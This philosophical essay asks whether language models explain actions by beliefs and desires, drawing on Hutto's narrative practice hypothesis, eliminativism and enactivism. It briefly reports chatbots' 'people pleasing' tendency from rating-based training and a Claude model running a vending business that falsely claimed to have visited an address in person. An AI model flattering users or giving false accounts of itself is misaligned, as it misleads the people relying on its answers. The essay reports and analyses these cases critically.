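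A better test would be to train two models on equal amounts of text, one of them without any stories about people's reasons, and compare how well they explain actions. Nobody could do this with children. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) identifies internal components that make a model's output more like a story, and removing them made the output less story-like. An easier test would be to check whether removing them also makes the model worse at explaining actions in terms of reasons. The researchers warn that a test that uses stories would be circular, because it can't show that narrative is what helps a model make sense of events.

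### Jane's trip to India

In 2023, the technology news site The Decoder applied the narrative practice hypothesis to GPT-4. The writer told the model that a friend named Jane had just flown to India, asked for help working out why, and invited it to ask questions if it needed more information. GPT-4 first asked about Jane and the background to her trip. The writer supplied some details, which the writer admits were stereotypical, and GPT-4 then listed possible reasons for the trip.

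This exchange leaves much open about whether GPT-4 meets Hutto's four requirements for a folk psychologist. It hardly tests a practical understanding of belief and desire, for which false-belief experiments are better evidence. It can't show whether GPT-4 represents the contents of beliefs, because writing "Jane thinks that" isn't enough to establish this. It is more informative about GPT-4's grasp of how beliefs and desires combine, since any sensible reason for flying to India involves both. But if the writer had said that Jane teaches yoga, GPT-4 might have answered that she wants to train with a master, which gives a desire and leaves the reader to add the belief that there is a suitable master in India. People shorten their explanations in the same way, so only a follow-up question could show whether the model can supply the missing belief.

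GPT-4 did best on the remaining requirement, sensitivity to the particular person, because it asked about Jane before suggesting anything. However, the prompt had invited questions. Stereotypical details also make it easy to give stereotypical reasons, even though a yoga teacher might also fly to India for a cousin's wedding.

Hutto would rather ask Jane herself, so the example mostly tests the part of the practice that matters least to him. The Decoder also says that a systematic study would be needed to show how far GPT-4's abilities extend.

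### Without an innate theory of mind

GPT-4 didn't use an innate theory of mind to handle Jane's story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on folk psychology, revised in November 2025, says that language models clearly have nothing like an innate module for understanding minds. It attributes their successes to regularities in the language people use when they give reasons, and leaves open whether they show genuine competence. Hutto wrote this version with Ian Ravenscroft, so it is not independent support for his hypothesis.

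The point does weaken one argument for an innate theory, which is that the language around children contains too little information for anyone to learn folk psychology from it. But models learn from far more language than children hear. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, estimate that the training text for GPT-3 was equivalent to about two million books. That is as much as 4,000 people would read in their lifetimes at 500 books each. A three-year-old has heard only a tiny fraction of this, so may need help from adults, from innate concepts or from both.

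A model might have a theory of mind even if it wasn't born with one. The Decoder writes that Hutto's rivals usually agree that theory of mind is a biological inheritance, but Gopnik thinks children build theirs from evidence. A theory theorist like Gopnik could say GPT-4 also built one, during training. Researchers have found that some models internally track both what a character believes and what is true, which fits this interpretation as well as Hutto's.

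### Ratings and a parent's corrections

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on human feedback. People rate its answers, and the developers adjust the model to make the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely. The Decoder suggests that this passes on the norms of reason-giving to the model, which would make the raters somewhat like Hutto's caregivers.

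Its evidence comes from the Johns Hopkins study. Davinci-2 was the only model that stayed below 80% even with worked examples, and the only one trained without this kind of human feedback. It was not bad at inference in general, since it scored 98% on other questions that required it to infer missing information but did not concern anyone's mind. This is suggestive, but Davinci-2 is only one model, and it may have differed from the others in further ways.

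A father correcting a child can explain that Little Red Riding Hood didn't know about the wolf yet, whereas a rating only marks an answer as better or worse. Some training doesn't even use human ratings. Barandiaran and Almendros describe methods in which another model judges the answers, or the model revises its own answers to fit a set of written principles.

Ratings also depend on approval, but a parent's correction need not. The girl's claim that her cup was empty was false because there was milk in it, even if her father was happy to give her more. But a model trained on ratings gets as much reward for a false answer as for a true one if the raters like both equally. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2026) points to the "people pleasing" tendency of many chatbots, which some developers are now trying to correct. Training on mathematics is more like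 looking into the cup, because a wrong step is wrong whoever approves of it, but reasons for action are harder to check.

Caregivers also ask questions and make sure that the child is following. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, tested whether models do this. They took 300 real conversations in which one person was supporting, teaching or persuading another. At each of that person's turns, they had a model write a reply to the same conversation so far. GPT-3.5's replies were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a follow-up question, a request for clarification or a simple acknowledgement such as "I see". The table shows the percentage of replies containing each in the emotional-support conversations:

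| | Follow-up question | Acknowledgement | Clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.8 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 with a prompt designed to help | 42.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4 | 12.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Mistral before preference training | 20.0 | 12.1 | 0.5 |
| Mistral after preference training | 16.0 | 19.1 | 0.9 |

A different prompt was enough to make GPT-3.5 ask more follow-up questions than people did, so GPT-4 may have asked about Jane in large part because the writer invited questions.

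The last two rows concern training on people's preferences between answers. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that it reduces this kind of checking, but in these figures only follow-up questions became rarer, while the other two kinds became more common. The timing of each matched people's less closely after the training, though these differences were small enough to be due to chance. Current models may behave differently, but the study gives no reason to think that training on preferences makes a model behave more like an attentive caregiver, or that it does for the model what such a caregiver does for a child.

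### Bodies, stakes and autonomy

Birhane and McGann (2024) argue in *Large Models of What?* that claims about models' linguistic abilities rest on two false assumptions: that a language is a complete thing a model could capture, and that data could contain all of it. In their view, language is something people do together, with their bodies and with something at stake. Babies play games of looking, reaching and taking turns long before they talk. Adults in conversation can repair misunderstandings, but they can also embarrass themselves or lose a friend.

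This is a good description of what written text leaves out, but it doesn't show how much of it people need in order to give reasons. Pen friends who have never met can explain their actions to each other by letter. Yet each of them has a life for the letters to be about, and Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model has nothing comparable. They set three conditions for being an autonomous agent and illustrate them with a bacterium that swims towards sugar:

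| Condition | Bacterium | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| It produces or sustains itself | It makes its own parts and membrane | People build it and keep it running |
| Its own survival makes things good or bad for it | Sugar sustains it and poison harms it | Developers choose the error that training reduces |
| It is the source of what it does | It moves itself towards the sugar | It responds to prompts, though it meets this condition partly when other software lets it plan and use tools |

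They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". Its text seems purposeful because it was trained on text that people wrote for a purpose. One of their supporting claims, that models never notice their mistakes unless prompted, is out of date. They also report that developers now build self-checking into models that reason at length.

A bacterium meets all three conditions for autonomy but doesn't explain its actions, so autonomy isn't enough for giving reasons. It may still be necessary, because people who give reasons usually have to answer for what they do. The woman who drove across the bridge she had called unsafe risked losing her colleagues' trust, while GPT-4 has nothing to lose if its guess about Jane is wrong.

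Cuffari and colleagues apply this argument to conversation, using the enactive theory of participatory sense-making. According to this theory, people make meaning together only if each remains autonomous. On their view, models aren't autonomous, so people can't make meaning with them in this way. A friend who hears about the same problem for the eleventh time may get tired or worried, or may question how the speaker describes it, while a chatbot can continue in the same tone indefinitely. Cuffari and colleagues think people develop through this kind of friction.

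*Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses the same theory but concludes that models do participate in making meaning. In what it calls "agency-loaning", users lend the exchange a direction, which the model amplifies without having a will of its own. The two sides disagree partly about the meaning of "participate", since both deny that the model has purposes. In the Jane example, the writer, not GPT-4, wondered about Jane and would have to decide which of GPT-4's reasons was plausible.

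*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) distinguishes language competence, language use and linguistic agency. Competence is the ability to recognise and produce linguistic forms, and use is the application of those forms in a task. Agency also requires that what an agent says, and what happens as a result, help form that agent. GPT-4 showed competence and use when it discussed Jane, but not agency in this sense. The paper also describes an artificial agent that learns language through social experience with consequences for itself, so this objection need not apply to every machine.

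### Doing language without understanding it

Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, attribute models' fluency to patterns in what people write. When they gave GPT-3 a question from a pandemic survey, it produced an answer about anxiety and intrusive thoughts that could easily have come from a participant. They compare language to a glove that has taken the shape of many people's hands. A model moves the glove without the living hand that a speaker puts into it, and readers supply the missing understanding. They admit that people also repeat familiar phrases without much thought. "She went to India to find herself" could be a cliché from a friend of Jane's as well as from GPT-4.

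This account partly supports Hutto, because it places the structure of reason-giving in public patterns rather than in a theory each speaker has. But the image of the empty glove is misleading, because some models change their answers appropriately when a detail affects what a character has seen. That requires some internal mechanism, even if the mechanism isn't understanding.

Wallis (2026), in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, claims that models "do" language rather than understand it. He adapts Wittgenstein's example of a child who learns to bring a slab when a bricklayer calls "slab!" At first, the child doesn't need to know that the word stands for anything. After they have built enough towers from three blocks and a pyramid, the child may pick up the pyramid before the bricklayer asks for it. The child may only have learned what usually comes next, though the bricklayer may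 assume that they share the goal of building a tower. The earlier *LLMs and the Human Condition* (2024) describes a boy whose mother mentions his homework while he is getting something to eat. He doesn't have to work out what she is thinking, because he recognises the routine of checking homework and plays his part in it.

GPT-4 may have handled the question about Jane in a similar way. When someone wonders why a friend did something, people usually ask about the circumstances and then suggest reasons, and a model could learn this routine from text. But Wallis goes too far in saying that, because practices consist of activities, models have no problem connecting symbols with the world. The child carries bricks, while the model has only learned from words. Wallis himself explains the advice to put glue on pizza by saying that models have never tasted glue. The problem is less serious for reason-giving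 than for bricklaying, because so much of reason-giving is talk.

### Stories before interaction

The child Wallis describes carries bricks before knowing what the words mean, and in Hutto's account children spend years interacting with people before they follow stories about reasons. A language model is first trained on such stories, along with a great deal of other text, and interacts with people only later, when they rate its answers or ask it questions.

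Language models pose a difficulty for Hutto. He says that children must be able to identify imaginatively with characters even to appreciate stories about reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, his hypothesis also grounds folk-psychological skill in non-representational capacities shaped by social interaction and narrative. If learning how beliefs and desires combine requires such capacities, language models shouldn't be able to learn it. If they can, early interaction must contribute something else, such as an understanding of what wanting and thinking are, or a reason to care what happens to a story's characters.

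Hutto can answer that stories shared with caregivers are only the normal route to folk psychology, and that he already allows for people who memorise the rules. But his rote learners know the principles and apply them awkwardly. Neither model was given a list of rules to memorise, and their results show almost the reverse pattern. GPT-4 was fluent about Jane, while GPT-4o was inconsistent when researchers systematically tested it on the principles.

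Evidence from models also can't settle Tollefsen's question of whether children learn from the book or from the caregiver. Models' training text includes study guides, interviews and online discussions in which people ask why someone did something and correct one another's answers, so a model learns from records of such conversations as well as from stories.

### Whose content is it?

Hutto and Myin hold that basic minds are directed at things without representing them, and that content comes from shared practices with public symbols. A language model doesn't fit easily into this account. It has no bodily life from which directedness could develop, yet it produces sentences that are true or false. If GPT-4 writes that Jane went to India for a wedding, radical enactivists need to explain where the sentence's content comes from.

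Radical enactivists can most easily answer that the content is borrowed. A sentence that GPT-4 writes is true or false because English speakers use those words as they do, and GPT-4 itself represents nothing. Barandiaran and Almendros similarly describe the model's intentionality as derived from its training text. On this view, a sentence can be false although nobody has made a mistake, as when a broken departures board shows the wrong time. Even human writers may not always represent what their sentences mean. Carl (2022), in *The Monitor Model and its Misconceptions*, asks how far translators rely on propositional content when they translate.

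Radical enactivists could also say that researchers ascribe content to a model's internal states because doing so helps explain what the model can do. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) discusses this deflationary view of content in cognitive science and finds that it fits well with radical enactivism. The view would let Hutto and Myin accept the probing experiments without agreeing that the states are literally true or false. But they couldn't extend it to everything people say and think, because they hold that people who have joined a shared practice really do have contentful thoughts.

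A bolder answer is that models have joined the practice and so have acquired content of their own. Models use public symbols, and they often withdraw a claim when someone points out that it is false. To exclude models, Hutto and Myin could require every participant to have a basic mind first. Children do start that way, but this doesn't show that every participant must.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions of the informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories of representation. Radical enactivists can't accept this argument, because Hutto and Myin reject these theories as accounts of content. If meeting such conditions were enough for content, the frog's visual system could represent the fly, which they deny.

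How models respond to correction could help decide whether their content is borrowed or acquired. A model that withdraws any claim the user disputes is following the user rather than a standard of truth. Cuffari and colleagues note that chatbots sometimes resist, for example by disputing that the Earth is flat. But on that subject a model could be following what most people have written. A fairer test would use a fact nobody has written about. For example, someone could show the model a photograph of Jane at a wedding in India, insist that she went only for the yoga, and see whether the model still mentions the wedding.

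## What a reason-giver without beliefs would show about eliminativism

Even if the model keeps mentioning the wedding no matter how often the user insists on the yoga, it might still have no opinion about why Jane went to India and no desire to get the answer right. If so, it would be explaining her trip by her beliefs and desires without having any of its own.

A system like this could seem to support two opposite conclusions about people. Both arguments start in the same way:

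1. Language models competently explain actions by beliefs and desires.
2. Language models have no beliefs or desires.
3. So giving such explanations competently doesn't require having beliefs or desires.

An eliminativist could add that our main evidence that people have beliefs is how they talk about their own and each other's reasons. If a system without beliefs can talk the same way, people's talk of reasons is not evidence that they have beliefs.

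Someone who regards folk psychology as a practice could reply that a model without beliefs gives reasons as people do without believing a theory of inner states, so the skill of giving reasons isn't such a theory. Eliminativists reject the things that a false theory posits. On this view, folk psychology isn't a theory, so it posits nothing for them to reject.

GPT-4o's inconsistent answers about Jason leave some doubt about the first premise. But newer models may do better, so we should ask what would follow if the premise were true.

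### Three questions about an explanation

Suppose a model says that David went to the garage because he thought the wine was there and wanted to put it out. It then recommends a red wine for his next party, and adds that it chose this wine because it wanted the party to go well. These two explanations raise three different questions:

| Question | Case | What follows if models have no beliefs or desires |
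|---|---|---|
| Does the explainer need beliefs and desires? | The model explains David's trip to the garage | It doesn't need them |
| Does the person who acted have them? | David goes to the garage | Nothing |
| Is a speaker's account of their own reasons true? | The model explains its own recommendation | The account is false, however sensible it sounds |

The model's lack of beliefs does not justify the eliminativist's conclusion that David has none, just as a blood-pressure monitor's lack of blood pressure is no reason to doubt that patients have it.

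Talk of reasons can be evidence of beliefs even if it can occur without them, just as smoke over a forest is evidence of a fire even though a smoke machine makes smoke without one. So the eliminativist's argument also fails as an argument about evidence. The eliminativist is right only that fluent talk isn't enough to show that beliefs exist. A model trained on horoscopes could explain any divorce by the position of Saturn, and its fluency wouldn't show that Saturn affects marriages.

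People who attribute beliefs to David can point to his behavior as well as to talk. He goes to the fridge if he gets Marta's text about moving the wine, and to the garage if he doesn't. Anyone who keeps track of what he believes can predict this difference. An eliminativist has to explain it in some other way, and a model's ability to talk about David doesn't help explain it.

Practice theorists also can't conclude that folk psychology isn't a theory just because a model without beliefs can give reasons. Such a model can explain why baking soda fizzes in vinegar without believing any chemistry, but chemistry is still a theory. The model would show only that a system can give reasons without believing a theory of mind. People might still rely on one. Even if they don't, their explanations could be false, so the argument that evidence can't refute a practice protects folk psychology only partly.

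The model's explanation of its own recommendation is more useful to the eliminativist. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) describes a Claude model that Anthropic put in charge of a vending machine business in its offices. The model claimed to have visited an address in person, and said it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver goods. Shevlin thinks such statements are weak evidence of a model's states of mind. Models learn from text in which people constantly mention their thoughts and feelings, so we would expect them to talk this way whether or not they had any.

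An eliminativist could say the same about people. If Hutto is right, children also learn to talk about reasons from what others say. Shevlin replies that people acquire these concepts through long physical and social contact with the world. This contact lets other people check what a child says. A girl who says she wants milk usually drinks it when she gets it. When Hutto's wife said she had been driving to their old garage, he didn't have to rely entirely on her word, because he had watched her pass the turning for the new one. But Hutto also holds that asking people is the best way to learn their reasons, and the vending machine case shows that a fluent answer proves little without such checks.

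### Reasons for denying that models have beliefs

People give different reasons for thinking that models have no beliefs, and the reason matters for eliminativism. A popular one is that a model only multiplies numbers to predict the next word. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that we can also explain what people do by describing their neurons. Most of us don't think that a description of someone's neurons competes with the explanation that they wanted wine. Anyone who thinks the arithmetic rules out beliefs in a model must either accept the same conclusion about people or explain why people are different.

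Denying beliefs to models would lead to eliminativism if the reason were that a complete mechanical description leaves no room for beliefs, since then nobody would have any. But an eliminativist could make that argument about brains without mentioning models. Other reasons for denying beliefs to models don't extend to people. If a model lacks beliefs because it changes its answer whenever someone rewords the question, David may still have them.

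Grzankowski and colleagues themselves favour cautiously attributing beliefs to models. People readily say that a chatbot knows or thinks something. Grzankowski and colleagues treat this as evidence about what such words mean, though later findings could defeat it. They compare "belief" with "plant". Scientists tell us that kelp isn't a plant, but everyday use of the word still helps them identify the right group of organisms. Everyday use of "belief" could similarly help researchers identify a simple kind of state that people and models share. Their candidate, which they call "F-belief" after Jerry Fodor, is an internal state that has content and plays the usual role of a belief in causing behaviour. A model could have F-beliefs even if human beliefs involve much more.

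Everyday practice is weak evidence in this case. People once attributed moods to the wind, as Churchland notes, and companies design chatbots to seem human, as Shevlin stresses. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that people might be wrong about chatbots. They add that if the arguments against models' having minds succeeded completely, this might justify replacing the everyday concept with scientific ones. But in their own example, scientists who decided that kelp wasn't a plant didn't conclude that there were no plants. Similarly, if people have been wrong to apply "belief" to chatbots, they may still be right to apply it to David.

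### Evidence from inside and outside the model

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. One of their main examples of representation is a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. By probing its internal activity, the researchers could tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. Millière and Buckner report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) that when researchers altered this activity to "flip" a square, the model's choice of move changed to suit the altered board. The model was therefore using the information. But Goldstein and Levinstein think representing the board isn't enough for belief, because beliefs also have to combine with desires to guide action.

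They leave open whether models meet this further condition. Some of the best evidence comes from coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs. These agents divide a large task into steps, test their work and try something else when a plan fails. We naturally say that such an agent wants to fix the program and believes the fault is in a particular file. However, users set the agents' goals, the agents typically start each session without memories of earlier ones, and a small change in the instructions can change what they do.

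The points about goals and memory aren't decisive. A cook can want to get an order right even though the customer chose the dish, and a patient who will forget today by tomorrow still has beliefs now. Instability is a more serious problem, as Goldstein and Levinstein recognise, because a belief should help explain what someone does in many situations. They suggest that each session might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied answers. The second idea is hard to test unless someone specifies beforehand which answers would please the user.

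People aren't perfectly consistent either. Jessica's (2026) blog post *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* recounts how an audience member objected to a speaker's use of "beliefs" for language models. The speaker answered that it isn't clear exactly what people's beliefs are, or that they are consistent. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfect consistency from models, but it doesn't show that models are consistent enough to have beliefs, or that people have none.

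Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think researchers should study what models do in varied situations before looking for beliefs inside them. Early probes for beliefs were unreliable. Millière and Buckner report that some probes trained to detect whether a model represents a statement as true did worse than chance on those statements' negations. Later probes have overcome many of these problems, but Friedman and Duede doubt that even a good probe could distinguish believing something from merely accepting it for some purpose.

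Suppose Marta believes that 20 guests will come to the party, but buys wine for 30 because running out would be embarrassing. While shopping, she accepts that 30 will come. If there were a wine shop next door, she would plan for 20, but her belief would be the same. If five guests cancelled, her belief would change. To find out whether a model believes something or only accepts it, researchers would have to vary both its evidence and what is at stake, over many conversations. Borrowing a comparison from neuroscience, Friedman and Duede say that nobody would discover flight by examining an ostrich feather on its own.

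This is good advice, though behaviour can mislead too. The story about David's wine showed that a simple rule can produce the right answers even if it doesn't depend on what he knows. Friedman and Duede don't reject probes, and the best evidence would come from using both methods.

Friedman and Duede also consider mindshaping. People might attribute beliefs to a model partly to make it behave consistently, as the woman's colleagues did with her when they asked about the bridge. They say this would require bringing models into the practices by which people regulate one another. If that worked, the premise that models have no beliefs might be true now but become false later because treating models as believers had changed them.

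### If belief is only a pattern

On some theories, we can find out what a system believes without looking inside it. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who tends to act, think and feel in certain ways, whatever brain structure is responsible. Similarly, David believes the wine is in the garage if he tends to look for it there, say it is there when asked, feel surprised when he finds it gone, and so on.

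If this is right, David, like the man with the umbrella, could have his belief even if no state of his brain had that content. Schwitzgebel answers the objection that "because he thought the wine was there" names an inner cause by saying that a glass can break because it was fragile, and fragility is a disposition.

Schwitzgebel holds that the pattern that makes up a belief includes conscious experiences such as surprise, so a system without consciousness could be at most a borderline believer. He uses "belief*" for the pattern without the experiences. A model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently gives that answer, draws the obvious conclusions, rarely produces anything that implies the opposite, and doesn't change its answer without new evidence.

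In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Schwitzgebel thought that models then probably had beliefs* about well-known facts, such as the capital of France, but not about many other things. Current models may answer more consistently.

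Schwitzgebel expects people to forget the asterisk, and gives an example much like the Maxi story. Someone moves a patient's pills while a nursing robot is out of the room, and the robot goes back to the drawer they were in. People will naturally explain its movement by saying that it thinks the pills are there.

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) also treats belief as a pattern, partly to give models the benefit of the doubt. ChatGPT told Frankish that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, Ukraine. When Frankish asked whether Balzac had been in Rome on his wedding day, it answered no. The easiest way to predict that answer is to suppose that ChatGPT believed the wedding was in Berdychiv. Even on this generous approach, Frankish concludes that models have only a limited range of mental states.

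Explaining other people's actions is a small part of the pattern that makes up belief. A model could therefore be good at explaining why David went to the garage and still have few beliefs of its own. But the more consistently it stands by its statements, draws conclusions from them and acts on them, the harder it is to deny that it has beliefs. The premise that the eliminativist and the practice theorist share would then gradually become less true.

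Shevlin also thinks that belief comes in degrees, and compares three views of models:

- On the "mindless machines" view, models have no mental states, and it is a mistake to talk as if they did.
- On the "mere roleplayers" view, talking that way is useful, but it is like talking about a character in a play.
- On the "minimal cognitive agents" view, models may have beliefs and desires in a limited sense.

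Shevlin finds the comparison with a play incomplete. An actor's own intentions explain why the character sounds angry. If the model has no intentions, something else must explain why treating it as a character with goals predicts its behaviour so well.

Shevlin is more sympathetic to the idea of minimal agents, because belief seems to be a shallow concept that depends little on how a system works inside. Mental imagery is a deeper concept. Some people report having no mental images but can still work out what an object would look like rotated. We say that they do this without imagery, not that they have a different kind of imagery. If belief worked like imagery, a model could do everything a believer does and still lack beliefs.

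It may also be unclear which thing has the beliefs. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that it could be the character the user talks to. They think the character may really have beliefs if we can't efficiently predict the conversation without attributing beliefs to it, even when computers in different cities produce its successive replies.

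They don't think a character has a mind whenever it is useful to pretend that it does. When two friends play a queen and a bard in a game of Dungeons & Dragons, attributing beliefs to the queen helps to predict what happens next. But the friends' minds explain the game more simply, so the queen has no beliefs. Whether a chatbot's character has beliefs therefore depends on whether the conversation has a simpler explanation, and people who think the model is only playing a role believe it does.

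### If models do have beliefs

If models have beliefs and desires, the eliminativist and the practice theorist both lose their example. A model that gave a competent explanation of David's trip would be a believer explaining another believer's action, just as Marta would be if she gave it. The practice theorist could no longer argue that the model explains actions without believing a theory, because it might believe one.

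But this wouldn't show that people have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents, which combine a language model with a written record of their observations and plans, can have beliefs and desires according to a wide range of theories. Fodor thought that people think in an inner language, and language agents fit that idea unusually well, since their "language of thought" is English. Some stricter theories require a believer's internal workings to resemble a human being's.

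Nobody has found English sentences in a human brain, so people may not match Fodor's description of a believer. Engineers could still build a machine that did, and eliminativism would then be true of people but false of the machine. Whether or not models have beliefs, we have to study people to find out whether people have them.

### Real but socially made

Hutto and Myin accept that adults have beliefs and desires, although Noë accuses them of eliminativism. They describe the mind as "duplex", with contentless and contentful forms of cognition that interact. When David walks to the garage, much of what guides his feet and hands may have no content. His belief that the wine is there has content because he has learned to make claims about where things are and to answer for them.

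Radical enactivism therefore offers a reason for denying beliefs to models that doesn't threaten human beliefs. On this view, a model would lack beliefs because it had never joined the practice from which people's contentful thoughts come. It doesn't matter that the model runs on arithmetic, or that nothing inside it has content of its own, since the same may be true of a human brain. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) makes a related point. It follows Wittgenstein in treating human language as part of what people do together, and warns against applying to AI systems the intuitions we use with one another.

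Even if beliefs are socially made, they can be real, as the ability to read is. Nobody could read without a society that writes, but whether a particular man can read is a fact about him, and all his neighbours could be wrong about it. The same is true of whether David believed that the wine was in the garage.

Hutto and Myin still have to say what makes it true that David believed the wine was there. They can't appeal to a contentful state of his brain. They could say, as Schwitzgebel does, that the pattern in what David says, does and feels makes it true. But Schwitzgebel thinks a believer's history doesn't matter, so a robot with the same pattern would have the same belief, even if it had come straight from the factory. To deny this, Hutto and Myin would have to explain what growing up among people who give reasons contributes to a belief besides producing the pattern.
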